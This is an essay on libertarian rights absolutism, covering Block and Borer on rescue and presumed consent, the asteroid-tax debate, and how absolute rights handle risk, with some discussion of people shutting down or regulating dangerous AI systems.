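*Risking Aggression* opens with a parody of Block, suggesting that it might be heroic to bully him into retirement because his writings provoke the state into spending more on propaganda. Borer then argues that most of Block's examples involve no violation, because the NAP requires only that people use property as its owner wishes. If the owner of the Coke machine wants the world to survive, he wants the soldier to shoot it, so the soldier violates nobody's rights. If the owner would rather keep his machine intact, shooting it is aggression and remains forbidden.

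Often the owner isn't there to ask. Borer doesn't think this rules out shooting, because nearly everything we do carries some risk of violating someone's rights. He imagines a man who will become the owner of a house at noon but doesn't know the time. As the day goes on, the man grows more confident that the house is his, though he can't be certain. He may walk in, but if it isn't noon yet, he is trespassing. Likewise, the soldier may gamble that the owner would agree, but he must accept punishment if he is wrong. Borer thinks this risk is part of what makes a rescuer heroic, rather than merely kind like someone who knows his help is wanted.

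Borer's view works better than Block's theory for everyday rescues. Borer can say that a drowning man who wanted help was never a victim. Block has to say that the swimmer who saves him commits assault, even if the man is delighted to be alive, and then rely on the man not to sue.

But Borer's version of presumed consent is stricter than the one that covers the doctor and the fainted passenger. For Borer, what matters is what the owner actually wanted, however reasonable the rescuer's guess. In one of his examples, a man with amnesia smashes the window of a car and drives off, believing he is stealing it. He has violated nobody's rights, because the car is his own. By the same reasoning, a careful rescuer who guesses wrong is an aggressor. If someone pushes a man out of the path of a truck and he turns out to be an actor filming a stunt, Borer holds the rescuer liable. Block blames the film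 company for not warning passers-by. Block's view is more convincing, since the company could easily have put up a sign.

It would also be hard to find out what the owner wanted, because a court could question him only after the world was safe. He would then know that under Block's penalties he would get two machines if he said he had been unwilling, and nothing if he said he had been willing. The court would do better to ask what almost anyone would have wanted while the bombers were in the air. That would bring Borer's rule closer to the doctor's.

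Block replies by stipulating that the owner would have refused, and asks whether Borer would then give up the NAP or the human race. Block says he himself isn't willing to give up mankind so lightly. Borer had already answered that the shooting would be forbidden in that case, so the stipulation doesn't expose a contradiction in his view. It does show that presumed consent isn't a general solution, because it permits the shooting only if the owner would have agreed to it.

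Block also objects to discussing uncertainty at this stage. He prefers to assume that everyone knows the facts, because libertarians can't yet agree on the easy cases. That is a sensible way to test a principle, but a rescuer has to decide without knowing the facts, and Borer at least addresses her situation.

### Is Block still an absolutist?

Calling rights absolute can mean that they never lapse, that violating them is always unjust and punishable, or that violating them is always morally wrong. Block accepts that rights never lapse. The soldier has to pay because the Coke machine belongs to its owner throughout. But Block rejects the claim that violating rights is always morally wrong, since he calls the soldier a hero. Rothbard left open whether it is always wrong, so Block goes further.

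It is harder to say whether Block thinks the violation is always unjust. In the Laffer curve article, he writes that it is "sometimes legitimate to violate the NAP" and that a man who holds someone captive to prevent a suicide acts compatibly with libertarianism if he is willing to accept the penalty. Five years later, Block calls such acts illicit and impermissible, though good. The later wording is absolutist in the same sense as Rothbard's, but the earlier wording seems to let anyone with a good enough reason violate a right if he accepts the penalty.

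In the rejoinder, Block says he would keep rent control to save the Earth because he wants to reduce violations of the NAP "as much as possible." This reason causes more trouble, since it makes respect for rights a goal to promote rather than a side constraint. It implies that he should pick one pocket to stop three others from being picked.

The goal of minimizing rights violations doesn't cover every disaster. An attack by Martians or American bombers would violate billions of people's rights, so shooting a Coke machine to prevent it would mean fewer violations overall. But an asteroid violates nobody's rights, so if the soldier needed change to warn the world about one, shooting the machine would only add a violation. Block would surely want him to shoot anyway, but Block's reason would have to be preventing the deaths rather than preventing rights violations.

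### A system whose owner won't switch it off

Suppose a company owns an AI system that is about to cause millions of deaths. Ruth discovers this and asks the company to switch it off. The company refuses, so she disables it without permission.

If Ruth is right about the danger and it is imminent, she might not need an exception. Block argues in *Rejoinder to Ayres on defense, punishment and gentleness* that a victim may do whatever is necessary to defend himself and his property, provided he uses the gentlest means that will work. Ruth is one of the people the system would kill, so she may disable it, but she shouldn't destroy it if disabling it is enough. She may act even if the owner refuses, just as she could stop his dog from biting a child.

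Borer's account leads to much the same result. He discusses someone looking after a gun whose owner demands it back. The keeper may refuse if the owner threatens him, but if the owner threatens a third person, the keeper has to guess whether that person would want him to keep the gun. Ruth can act for herself, and she can safely guess that most of the millions would want her to act for them too.

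The two theories give different answers if Ruth can stop the system only by shutting down equipment that belongs to a neighbour, who has nothing to do with the danger and also refuses. His equipment, like the Coke machine, threatens nobody. Borer would forbid her to touch it, even though millions will die. Block would tell her to shut it down and thank her, but would still make her pay for the damage. If she ruined equipment worth $4 billion, she would owe its value plus the same amount again, or $8 billion. Ruth couldn't pay that. If she had saved all eight billion people on Earth, they could cover it by giving a dollar each, though libertarians couldn't force them to contribute.

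The example has so far assumed that Ruth is right and that everyone knows it. In practice, if she succeeds, the disaster doesn't happen, and the owner of the system can say it never would have. She then has to prove that it would have happened without her. If she can't, Rothbard's rule for police who beat a suspect they can't convict, which Borer cites with approval, suggests that a court should treat her as an aggressor. Her plea of self-defence, which seemed to make exceptions unnecessary, could therefore fail in court even if she saved millions of people.

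The prospect of punishment might at least make Ruth check her facts. Suppose she expects to live another forty years, and will spend ten of them in prison if she disables the system, whether or not she was right. If she cares only about herself, she will act when she thinks the chance of disaster is above one in four, because the chance of saving forty years then outweighs the ten she is sure to lose. If the court will release her when she proves she was right, and she is confident of proving it, the threshold falls to one in five.

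Someone who cares about the other people in danger will act on a much smaller chance. That is welcome if she has judged the danger well, but the threat of prison will also do little to stop her if she has badly misjudged it. If the system she disables runs hospitals, her mistake could kill many people, and punishing her would not bring them back.

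## May people be taxed to stop an asteroid?

Ruth could blame the company that refused to switch off its system, but nobody is to blame for an asteroid. The usual way to pay for stopping one would be a tax, and many of the people taxed would never have agreed to it. In February 2011 Sasha Volokh explained on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, why he doubted that such a tax could be just.

He had no constitutional objection, since he agreed that Congress may spend tax money to protect the Earth. His doubt was moral:

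1. Taxing people violates their rights.
2. A government may violate people's rights only if it thereby protects people's rights to a greater extent.
3. An asteroid that kills people does not violate their rights.
4. So a government may not tax people merely to stop an asteroid.

Volokh accepts taxes for police, courts and the army because he thinks these protect people's rights more than taxation violates them. An absolutist such as Rothbard denies that this justifies violating anyone's rights, and would refuse the police tax too. Volokh's argument requires that taxes be justified only when they protect rights in this way, though he doesn't write "only". Otherwise, a government might have another good reason to tax people, such as keeping them alive.

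He allowed one exception. If news of the asteroid would cause mass looting, a government could tax people to deflect it, because that would prevent the looting. He added that this wouldn't apply if the public didn't know about the asteroid. Nor would it apply if people knew but would stay peaceful. Even if they would loot, his principle seems to favour hiring extra police and letting the asteroid hit, if that would stop the looting at a lower cost to taxpayers.

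Volokh said the view made him uncomfortable, and that he was open to persuasion.

### Insane, or merely consistent?

The economist Brad DeLong replied with a post titled "Empirical Proof That America's Libertarians Are Completely Insane". TaxProf Blog lists nine posts in the quarrel, four of them by DeLong. The libertarian legal scholar Ilya Somin wrote "Libertarianism and Asteroid Defense", then a second post complaining that DeLong had misrepresented his position.

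DeLong pointed out that Volokh's reasoning would also condemn taxes for lightning rods and for trimming trees along public roads. This is fair, since Volokh had mentioned lightning and falling trees. DeLong also took Volokh to mean that it would be immoral to warn people about the asteroid, because they might start looting. The economist Robert Murphy corrected this in the Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. Volokh had mentioned looting only as a possible justification for the tax. Still, someone who wants to minimize rights violations has a reason to keep the asteroid secret.

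Libertarians who accept a small state can answer that asteroid defence is a public good. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason explains that protecting one more person from an asteroid costs little, while excluding people who haven't paid is very hard. Few people would therefore pay voluntarily, and the article concludes that asteroid defence is generally a job for government. This explains why a tax might be the only practical way to raise the money, but Volokh could agree and still ask what makes the tax just.

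Murphy defended Volokh, although his own position is stricter. He thinks taxation is theft even when it pays for police, and he rejects Volokh's exception for preventing greater rights violations. But he agrees with Volokh that people may not be taxed to stop an asteroid. He considers the asteroid an exaggerated version of a familiar case, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save three patients. The patients would otherwise die of natural causes, as the asteroid's victims would, but the surgeon still may not kill to save them.

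Murphy also asked whether DeLong would torture 1,000 infants to death if Martians threatened to blow up the Earth otherwise, and whether he could at least understand someone who refused. DeLong probably could, but someone who refuses to torture infants can still collect a hundred dollars from each taxpayer. The surgeon's victim loses his life, while the taxpayer loses only a hundred dollars. Murphy's examples show that saving lives doesn't justify everything, but he needs to show that it can't justify taking money.

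### A rifle and a hundred-dollar device

David Friedman had posed the asteroid problem to his fellow libertarians more than twenty years earlier, in *The Machinery of Freedom* (Friedman 1989). He begins with a smaller disaster. A madman is about to fire into a crowd, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a rifle within reach. Its owner, a well-known misanthrope, has often said that nobody may use it without his permission, even to save hundreds of lives.

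On the usual libertarian theory, people in the crowd have no right to take the rifle, because its owner isn't responsible for the madman. Friedman still thinks it is obviously desirable that someone takes it. These two views don't contradict each other, but they leave him hoping that someone will take the rifle while disapproving of whoever does, and he finds that uncomfortable.

Friedman then tries replacing "never initiate coercion" with a rule to minimise total coercion. This rule resembles Volokh's principle and lets the crowd take the rifle. But it also lets me steal your hundred-dollar rifle if that is the only way to stop a thief from taking two hundred dollars from me, and Friedman thinks stealing it would be wrong.

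The rule also fails when an asteroid is about to kill everyone and you can stop it only by stealing a hundred-dollar piece of equipment. Taken literally, the rule requires you to let the asteroid hit. Being killed by a rock isn't coercion, so the theft wouldn't prevent any. Friedman points out that the impact would end coercion permanently, because nobody would be left to coerce anyone.

Volokh could reply that he wants people to enjoy their rights, which they cannot do if they are dead. But then he could easily justify a tax that keeps eight billion people alive.

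Friedman says he would steal the equipment. He expects other libertarians to try to avoid the question. Some might say the owner would consent because he would die too, much as Borer later said about the Coke machine. Others might say the thief could be wrong about the asteroid. Friedman blocks both replies by making the owner old, tired of living and not very fond of other people, and by stipulating that everyone agrees they will all die without the theft.

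He concludes that most libertarians don't believe the absolute principle they state, because they value rights highly but not infinitely. They find it easy to say they would respect rights whatever the consequences, because they expect the result to be the most attractive society in history.

This is convincing as a claim about most libertarians, but it doesn't refute someone who really would let the asteroid hit, or a Rothbardian who would steal the equipment and admit that he had acted unjustly. Friedman's two questions allow the second answer.

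Friedman's other example, conscription, is closer to a tax because it coerces a whole population. He imagines that a vicious totalitarian state invades and that soldiers are so likely to die that no sensible, selfish person would enlist at any wage. Each person correctly reasons that his own decision won't determine what everyone else does. Friedman would rather have his own government enslave everyone temporarily than have the invader do it permanently. But he opposes conscription in practice, because he thinks a government with that power would probably use it when it shouldn't.

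### Could a hero raise taxes?

In *David Friedman and Libertarianism*, Block (2011) gives his usual answer about the rifle. In a passage that the libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester quotes, Block writes that "some hero would grab the gun" and would then owe its owner a debt, though a private court would probably treat him leniently.

Block applies the same theory to conscription. In *Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory* (2019), he says that a hero should impose the draft, drive off the invader and then accept the penalty for temporary slavery. It is hard to see how Block could then object to a hero who taxed people to stop an asteroid.

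But the hero would struggle to pay the penalty. If he took $100 from each of 100 million people and spent the $10 billion on the rocket, he would owe $20 billion under Block's rule that a thief returns what he took and the same amount again. He could probably raise that only by taxing people again. Most of his victims would presumably forgive him, since he had saved their lives, but anyone who objected could insist on being paid.

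In *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011*, Lester objects that calling someone a hero doesn't explain how libertarian theory permits what he does. Lester thinks rights are very strong but can give way to one another, and that the crowd's right not to be murdered clashes with the owner's right to his rifle. Block replies that these rights don't clash, because the madman has no right to shoot and the owner isn't threatening anyone. Block has the stronger argument, because Lester himself accepts that the crowd has no right to be rescued by a third party. A clash is even harder to find with an asteroid, since nobody is violating anyone's right not to be murdered.

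Lester also suggests a right to self-preservation, which would cover defence against asteroids. Block objects that such a right would oblige other people to feed, clothe and house anyone who might otherwise die. A right that only allowed people to take what they needed in an emergency wouldn't create that obligation, but Block would reject that version too.

Lester's idea that full compensation puts a violation right is more promising. He says compensation should leave the victim no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Without the tax the taxpayer would have died, so the rescue seems to compensate him. Lester doesn't count benefits that a wrongdoer provides by accident. If a vandal breaks your window and happens to let out a dangerous build-up of gas, he still owes you for the window. But that exclusion doesn't cover the asteroid tax, because its purpose is to save the taxpayer.

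Libertarians will dislike this argument because a government could use it to charge people for any service it considered worth the money. It also fails for Friedman's old man, who is tired of living and would rather have kept his hundred dollars.

### What would defeat the presumption?

Volokh first heard the asteroid example from Bryan Caplan, who used it against Volokh's view. Caplan and Michael Huemer are presumptive libertarians, so they can support the tax without giving up libertarianism. They hold governments to the same standard as everyone else, so they accept a tax only if the reason for it would also justify a private citizen in taking the money.

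A tax to build an opera house fails this test, since nobody thinks a music lover may rob his neighbours to build one. The asteroid tax passes if Friedman may steal the device. Someone who holds this view should still ask whether the asteroid is coming, whether the money would stop it, and whether people would give enough without force. If people would give enough, the presumption stands and the tax is wrong.

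Those questions are easy when astronomers can see the asteroid coming, but governments mostly have to decide whether to pay for telescopes and tests against a danger that may not arrive for millions of years. *A Note on the Libertarian Asteroid Dilemma* (2011) quotes the astronomer Chris Impey, who says that a rock big enough to kill all large land animals hits the Earth about every 100 million years. If such a rock killed all eight billion people, the expected loss would be about 80 lives a year, which might justify buying a cheap telescope but would hardly justify a heavy tax.

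The result changes if future people count. Huemer estimates in *The Case for Tyranny* that 100 trillion people may be still to come, which would make the expected loss a million lives a year. One of his readers commented that, once the long term counts, its consequences will outweigh any constraint on how we may treat people. If so, almost any tax or ban that even slightly reduced the chance of extinction could defeat the presumption. To prevent this, a presumptive libertarian would have to give less weight to people who may never exist, or refuse to let tiny probabilities justify force.

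Another weakness of Caplan's view is that it doesn't specify how good a reason must be to justify force. He argued on Econlib that absolute theories are refuted by counterexamples, but his own view escapes them partly because it is vague on this point. It does put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force, and the opera tax doesn't meet that burden. But two people can accept the view and still disagree about nearly every tax that might prevent a disaster.

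### What can an extreme case prove?

Caplan meant the asteroid as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Volokh replied that such an argument "doesn't work against someone who's willing to be absurd", and said he might be such a person.

Caplan argues that Volokh's principle is false because it forbids a tax to stop an asteroid, and he holds that such a tax is permissible. Volokh can start from the principle instead and conclude that the tax isn't permissible. Both arguments are valid. The example proves only that nobody can consistently accept both the principle and the tax, so people have to decide which of the two they are surer of.

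A critic can then ask why anyone is so sure of the principle. Murphy appeals to our judgement that a surgeon may not kill for organs. If such judgements count as evidence, so does the judgement that we may tax people to prevent extinction. Murphy could reply that we judge familiar cases better than strange ones. That is often true, but the surgeon case isn't very familiar either.

Other absolutists rely on arguments instead. Hans-Hermann Hoppe claims that people can't consistently deny that they own their bodies, because they have to use them to argue. *A Note on the Libertarian Asteroid Dilemma* objects that needing your body for a debate doesn't give you an absolute right to it, let alone to anything else. It adds that a theory without a credible justification is a very poor reason to accept extinction. A theory with an excellent justification might be worth keeping despite an appalling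 result, but the objection to Hoppe's argument is strong.

People can also question whether extinction must be prevented. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a button that would deflect an asteroid and wasn't sure that you should press it, because the impact would end a great deal of suffering. A writer for the Mises Institute called this one of the strangest arguments he had ever read, and said most of us would think you obviously should press it. An absolutist can agree with the writer, since pressing the button violates nobody's rights. But if it is fair to reject Crisp's argument because it might let everyone die, it seems fair to reject absolutism for the same reason.

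The remaining option is to deny that the case could arise. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2011), mocked this response in *The Onion meets Poe's Law*, predicting that libertarians would soon claim that asteroids don't exist or that NASA had fiddled the data on their orbits. This was unfair to Volokh, who accepted the example and its awkward result. Asteroids do exist, and people may be able to deflect them. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* reports that NASA successfully tested asteroid deflection in 2022.

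Libertarians more often deny that stopping an asteroid would require a tax. Another Mises Institute article predicts that private groups would somehow find the resources and that a government would make things worse. A reader of *A Note on the Libertarian Asteroid Dilemma* argued that people too stupid to contribute would hardly be smart enough to vote for the tax. But people who aren't stupid might also not contribute, because each of them, like Friedman's reluctant soldier, can see that his own hundred dollars won't decide whether the rocket flies. He can still vote for a tax that makes everyone pay.

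Whether people would give enough is a factual question, and even if we were confident that they would, the principle could still fail in another case. Friedman points out that anyone who claims that violating rights never does any good must answer every proposed counterexample, because a single one would refute the claim. When *Liberty* magazine asked libertarians about hard cases, such as whether a guard should shoot through a hostage, Rothbard replied that these problems "mainly miss the boat" (Kinsella 2026). He may have been right that they distract libertarians from politics, but his argument that such cases are rare only defends a rule for normal times, which is not an absolute rule.

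### When a disaster has an author

Volokh's argument depends on nobody having sent the asteroid, and an attempt to deflect it could change that. The article in Reason discusses an asteroid heading for Europe, and raises the question of why China should accept the risk that a deflection attempt will bring it down there instead. If that happened, the Chinese victims could blame the people who moved it.

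An AI disaster would start with a company's decision to build and run the system. If building and running it violates the rights of the people it endangers, Volokh could support a tax to prevent that, just as he supports taxes for the police. A strict absolutist would still reject the tax but could support using force against the developers.

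## How can an absolute right deal with risk?

A company that builds a dangerous AI system may never hurt anyone. People who want to stop it have to act before they know whether it will, so they must decide whether merely imposing a risk of harm violates rights, and how large the risk must be to do so.

Risk is a hard problem for absolutists because almost every act might kill someone who never agreed to the risk. You might hit a child while driving to buy bread, and a spark from your barbecue might set fire to your neighbour's house. If an absolute right not to be killed forbids any chance of killing, you may not drive or light the barbecue, however much good it would do. If it forbids only actual killings, you can't tell whether a risky act is permitted until you see whether it kills someone.

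Jackson and Smith raised this problem for absolutists in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Huemer extended it to every theory on which one kind of reason always outranks another. All three think absolutists have no good answer.

### Rules that forbid too much or too little

Let p be the probability that an act violates someone's right, given the evidence the person acting has. If p is 1, an absolutist must refrain whatever the benefit, so the dispute is about lower values of p.

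The strictest rule forbids every act that has any chance of violating a right. Huemer points out that even staying in bed may break this rule, because you might have forgotten a promise to be somewhere else. The rule would also forbid all criminal punishment, because no trial can rule out every possibility that the defendant is innocent.

Another approach is to treat a violation as infinitely bad and then calculate the act's expected value. To do this, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If a trip to the shops is worth b when nobody gets hurt, its expected value is:

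p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × b = −∞

The answer is the same for every p above zero, so this approach forbids whatever the strictest rule forbids. It also treats all risks as equally bad. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Any of three drugs could cure him, but the first has a 20% chance of killing him, the second a 1% chance, and the third a one in a hundred million chance. The doctor should obviously use the third, but all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation gives her no reason to prefer it.

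A rule that forbids only acts that are certain to violate rights has the opposite fault. It forbids too little, because hardly any act is certain to violate a right. Suppose a man loads five chambers of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The stranger has a five-in-six chance of being killed, yet the rule would permit the shot if enough good might come of it.

Absolutists could instead judge acts by what actually happens, as Kris Borer does when he counts a careful rescuer who guesses wrong as an aggressor. A court can use that standard after an accident. But in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) argues that people cannot follow a similar standard when they have to decide what to do.

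The remaining option is to forbid only intended harm, as the doctrine of double effect does. It says you may never harm an innocent person on purpose, but you may sometimes cause harm you foresee but don't intend. A driver who knows she might hit someone therefore does nothing wrong. Huemer replies that absolutists allow intentional force against the guilty, so they still have to decide how sure they must be that someone is guilty. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he never meant to kill innocent people, since his plan would have worked equally well if everyone there had been a soldier. Defenders of the doctrine would answer that he had good reason to think they were civilians. They then have to say how good a reason he needed, which is again a question about probability.

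A rule about intention would also let AI developers take almost any risk for a large enough benefit, because they don't intend anyone's death.

### A cut-off, and two skiers

That leaves a cut-off, p*. A large enough benefit can justify the act if p is below p*, but no benefit can if p is above it.

Suppose p* is 1%, and a firm wants to run two safety tests that would each save many lives. Each test has an independent 0.6% chance of killing a bystander. The probability that at least one test kills someone is 1 − 0.994 × 0.994, or about 1.2%. The firm may therefore run each test, but it may not run both.

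Huemer thinks this breaks a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and may do the other whether or not you do the first, you may do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where one act changes the effect of the other. For example, a bomb disposal officer might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but blow herself up by cutting both. The firm's tests are different because they have no effect on each other.

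In Jackson and Smith's example, two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Each skier may be doing this on purpose, in which case the theory permits shooting him, or he may have no idea, in which case it forbids it. If the chance that each is innocent is just below the cut-off, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the cut-off, so you may not shoot both.

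An absolutist could say that the cut-off applies to the combined risk of everything you do. After running one test, the firm would have used up most of its risk allowance. Huemer applies this rule to criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is one in 100,000, which is a thousand times stricter than our cut-off. After about a thousand convictions, the chance that they have punished an innocent person passes 1%, and they would have to stop convicting people. Giving each juror a separate allowance is no better, because someone who had sat on a jury before might need stronger evidence to convict than a first-time juror on the same case.

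Tarsney prefers to apply the cut-off to each choice separately and ignore the total, so you may shoot both skiers. He would even let you kill them with a single bullet, as long as you could also have shot them one at a time, because you are making two choices. If your only options are to shoot both or neither, you face one choice with a risk above the cut-off, so you may not fire. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

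Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008; a different Borer) offer a more attractive reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*. They suggest that the prohibition may rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. If the firm's two tests endanger different bystanders, each bystander faces a 0.6% risk and nobody faces 1.2%, so nobody can object. The courts may also stay open, because each defendant runs only a small risk of unjust punishment, even though the system is certain to punish somebody unjustly.

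Huemer answers with a case in which a soldier can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the cut-off is 10%, he may not shoot the man. But each city has only a 10% chance of being the target, so he may let the computer destroy one. Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. With a cut-off of one in a million, someone may still kill a thousand people picked at random from the world's population, because each person's chance of dying would be one in eight million.

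The individualist reply also fails when separate risks fall on the same people. Huemer grants that this is less common, but risks of human extinction fall on everyone. If two AI companies each run an independent 0.6% risk of killing everyone, each person on Earth faces a risk of about 1.2%. Everyone has grounds to object to the total, even though neither company has passed the cut-off.

### Torches, aircraft and nuclear power

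Libertarians face a version of the problem even when chance is not involved. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman observes that someone who fires a powerful laser at your front door violates your property rights. But light from my torch also lands on your door. If you have an absolute right to decide what happens to your property, the strength of the beam should not matter, so I need your permission to switch on the torch.

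The philosopher Peter Railton made a related argument about pollution in "Locke, Stock, and Peril" (1985). On a strict reading of natural property rights, factory smoke that drifts across a boundary is a trespass. Enforcing those rights would therefore shut down much of the industry that their defenders usually want to protect.

Friedman then turns to effects that are unlikely. If I put one bullet in a revolver, spin the cylinder and point it at your head, most people think you have the right to knock it out of my hand before I fire. But what if the revolver has a million chambers? A pilot who takes off also creates a small chance of killing people below.

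In 2013 the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski borrowed the revolver example for a list of reasons to reject the non-aggression principle (NAP), one of which was that it treats risk as all-or-nothing. Most of us judge a risk by how likely and how serious the harm is, how useful the activity is and what a safer alternative would cost. Zwolinski thinks the NAP cannot take any of these factors into account, so it must either permit every risk that has not yet hurt anyone or forbid every risk.

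One libertarian defender of the non-aggression principle (NAP) replied that pointing a pistol at someone is a threat, and so counts as aggression even if the gun is never fired. The defender treated the risk of accidental damage differently, and argued that people who dislike the risk of driving can stay off the roads, and people who worry about planes can move, since they don't own the sky above them. Walter Block similarly holds that flights over your house don't violate the NAP, and that the risks of nuclear power are legitimate.

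This reply explains why the revolver and the plane seem so different, but it relies on people being able to move away. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wanted a bias against any right to protection from risk. Gerald Sauer quotes him in *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) but thinks that someone who already lives in a place has not accepted a danger that arrives later. If residents had to buy the surrounding land to stay safe, people could threaten to start dangerous businesses nearby and demand money not to. If the danger is human extinction, people cannot escape it by moving.

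Block's position also needs a limit, because he doesn't think private individuals may own nuclear weapons. He could say that nobody can use such a bomb against an attacker without killing bystanders, whereas a power station harms nobody if it works properly. That distinction is sensible, but it gives him no grounds for closing a power station that has a one-in-three chance of exploding, which most people would want to close.

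### Nozick's compensation

Nozick gave risk much more attention than most libertarians do. He first asks whether people may cross someone's boundary as long as they pay for the damage. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines hearing that a man slipped outside a house, broke his arm and won $2,000. You might think the man did well. But if someone told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month jumping at noises.

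Nozick argues that a system that allowed assaults as long as the victims were compensated would frighten everybody, including people who were never attacked and would get nothing for their fear. He thinks this is a reason to prohibit such acts even if the victims are fully compensated. He wouldn't extend the argument to someone who might borrow your car and pay you for it, because that doesn't frighten people in the same way. He adds that a rule allowing injuries only with compensation would in effect forbid any injury that nobody could compensate.

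Both points count heavily against imposing a risk of extinction, since such a risk frightens people and nobody would be alive to receive compensation. But Nozick also says that fear is not enough on its own, because an act must cross a boundary before anyone may consider prohibiting it. He still has to say how large a risk must be to cross a boundary.

Nozick considers a rule that limits expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The rule would treat a small chance of death like a larger chance of a broken arm. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit would have to be a penny's worth of harm. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death already does that much expected harm, so the rule would ground every aircraft. He finds it hard to imagine any principled way for the tradition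 to draw the line.

Nozick's solution is to let people prohibit some risky activities if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. For example, they may stop an epileptic from driving, but must compensate him for the inconvenience. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he uses the same idea to justify the state. The dominant protection firm may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights, because private enforcement is dangerous, but it must compensate them.

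Under Nozick's view, a government could perhaps ban the training of a dangerous AI system if it compensated the developers. It might not owe them much. Nozick didn't think anyone owed a man compensation for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on other people, so to claim compensation the developers would have to show that their work was more like driving than Russian roulette.

Absolutists reject this solution. Warren argues that Nozick has quietly replaced absolute rights with restricted ones. In a chapter that Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard objects that once fear of a risky activity justifies force, any tyranny becomes possible. He would allow force only against a threat that is direct and already under way.

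Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, objects that Nozick looks at each risky act on its own, as something one person does to another, when in ordinary life everyone both creates and bears risks. Drivers, for example, endanger one another. Rabinowitz favours public rules that divide up permission to take risks, and probably a democratic procedure for choosing who makes the rules.

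Rothbardians would reject the democratic procedure, but they could use the point about mutual risk. If nearly everyone drives and benefits from it, people can plausibly be said to accept the risk from one another's driving. The argument doesn't cover advanced AI, because a few companies create the risk for billions of people who have never trained a model.

### Respect for both sides

Sauer thinks that libertarian theory as it stands cannot settle disputes about risk, so he tries appealing to respect for persons. He notes that respect "cuts both ways", because people want others not to endanger them but also not to interfere with everything they do. A neighbour who demands a ban on barbecues respects you too little, and so does one who stores dynamite under your bedroom window.

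He therefore looks for numbers that both sides could accept. He thinks that a lifetime risk of serious injury of one in 100 is plainly too high, and that one in 100,000 is too low to complain about. In between, at about one in 10,000, neither side clearly wins, and he converts this into an annual risk of about one in a million. He would let you stop an activity that exposes you to ten times that annual risk, but not one that exposes you to a tenth of it. When the risk is close to one in a million, he thinks the two sides should compromise. For example, a company that keeps explosives in a shed could buy a reinforced concrete box for a few hundred dollars, and the man in the office next door could pay part of the cost.

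This standard would let people stop AI developers if the more worried experts are right. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is roughly 1% a year, about a thousand times the level at which Sauer would let people intervene. But AI experts disagree enormously, and Sauer expects estimates to vary most for radically new technologies. He would require people who want to stop an activity to first show a judge reasonable grounds for concern. The company would then have to prove that the activity was safe.

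Strict libertarians usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force, with good reason, since the force may fall on innocent people. Suppose the cut-off is a 1% chance of violating rights, and officials think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system will kill people. The developers may not run it. But if the officials close the laboratory, there is a 90% chance that they are using force against people whose system would have harmed nobody. If those people count as innocent, closing the laboratory exceeds the cut-off by even more than running the system does. The rule therefore forbids both running the system and using force to stop it.

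One answer is that imposing a risk above the cut-off violates rights even if no harm results. You may then knock the revolver out of my hand without checking whether the chamber is empty. If developing an AI system imposes such a risk, its developers would be aggressors, and officials could stop them without wronging anyone.

But the officials must be right about the size of the risk, and the developers may have test results that the officials have never seen. If there is a 30% chance that the risk, judged on all the evidence, is below 1%, the officials run a 30% risk of coercing people who have stayed within their rights. An absolutist who applies the 1% cut-off as strictly to the officials as to the developers would forbid the shutdown.

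Most people would reply that a mistaken shutdown costs a company some money, while a mistaken launch could kill everyone. James Johnston, an oil company economist who commented on Sauer's article, objected that it ignored the size of the damage. He expected people to go to court over risks whose probability times damage was well above the everyday level. An absolutist can't easily use this reply, because it weighs violating the developers' rights against the lives that would be saved.

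In *Absolutist AI*, a paper on training AI systems to obey absolute prohibitions, Barrington (2023) tries to account for the size of a harm without giving up absolutism. He multiplies the probability of each violation by the number of people it would affect and rounds the result. If we round to the nearest hundredth, a 0.4% chance of killing one person is 0.004 expected deaths, which rounds to zero, so a good enough benefit can justify it. The same chance of killing a billion people is four million expected deaths, which no benefit can justify.

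Barrington's rule handles extinction much better than a single cut-off for probability. But under this rule, a small chance of killing many people would be worse than a large chance of killing one, so absolutists who deny that deaths add up can't use it. It also brings back the allowance. Someone could split a certain killing into a thousand small risks that each round to zero. Barrington suggests preventing this by rounding more finely for people who have already taken risks.

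### Where does the number come from?

Absolutists often reject the threshold view because nobody can say why fifty deaths would justify a murder if forty-nine would not. A probability cut-off faces the same objection. Tarsney asks why it would be wrong to go to a football match when there is a 28% chance that you promised to be elsewhere, if it is permissible at 27%. Anyone who rejects the first cut-off as arbitrary has to reject the second too.

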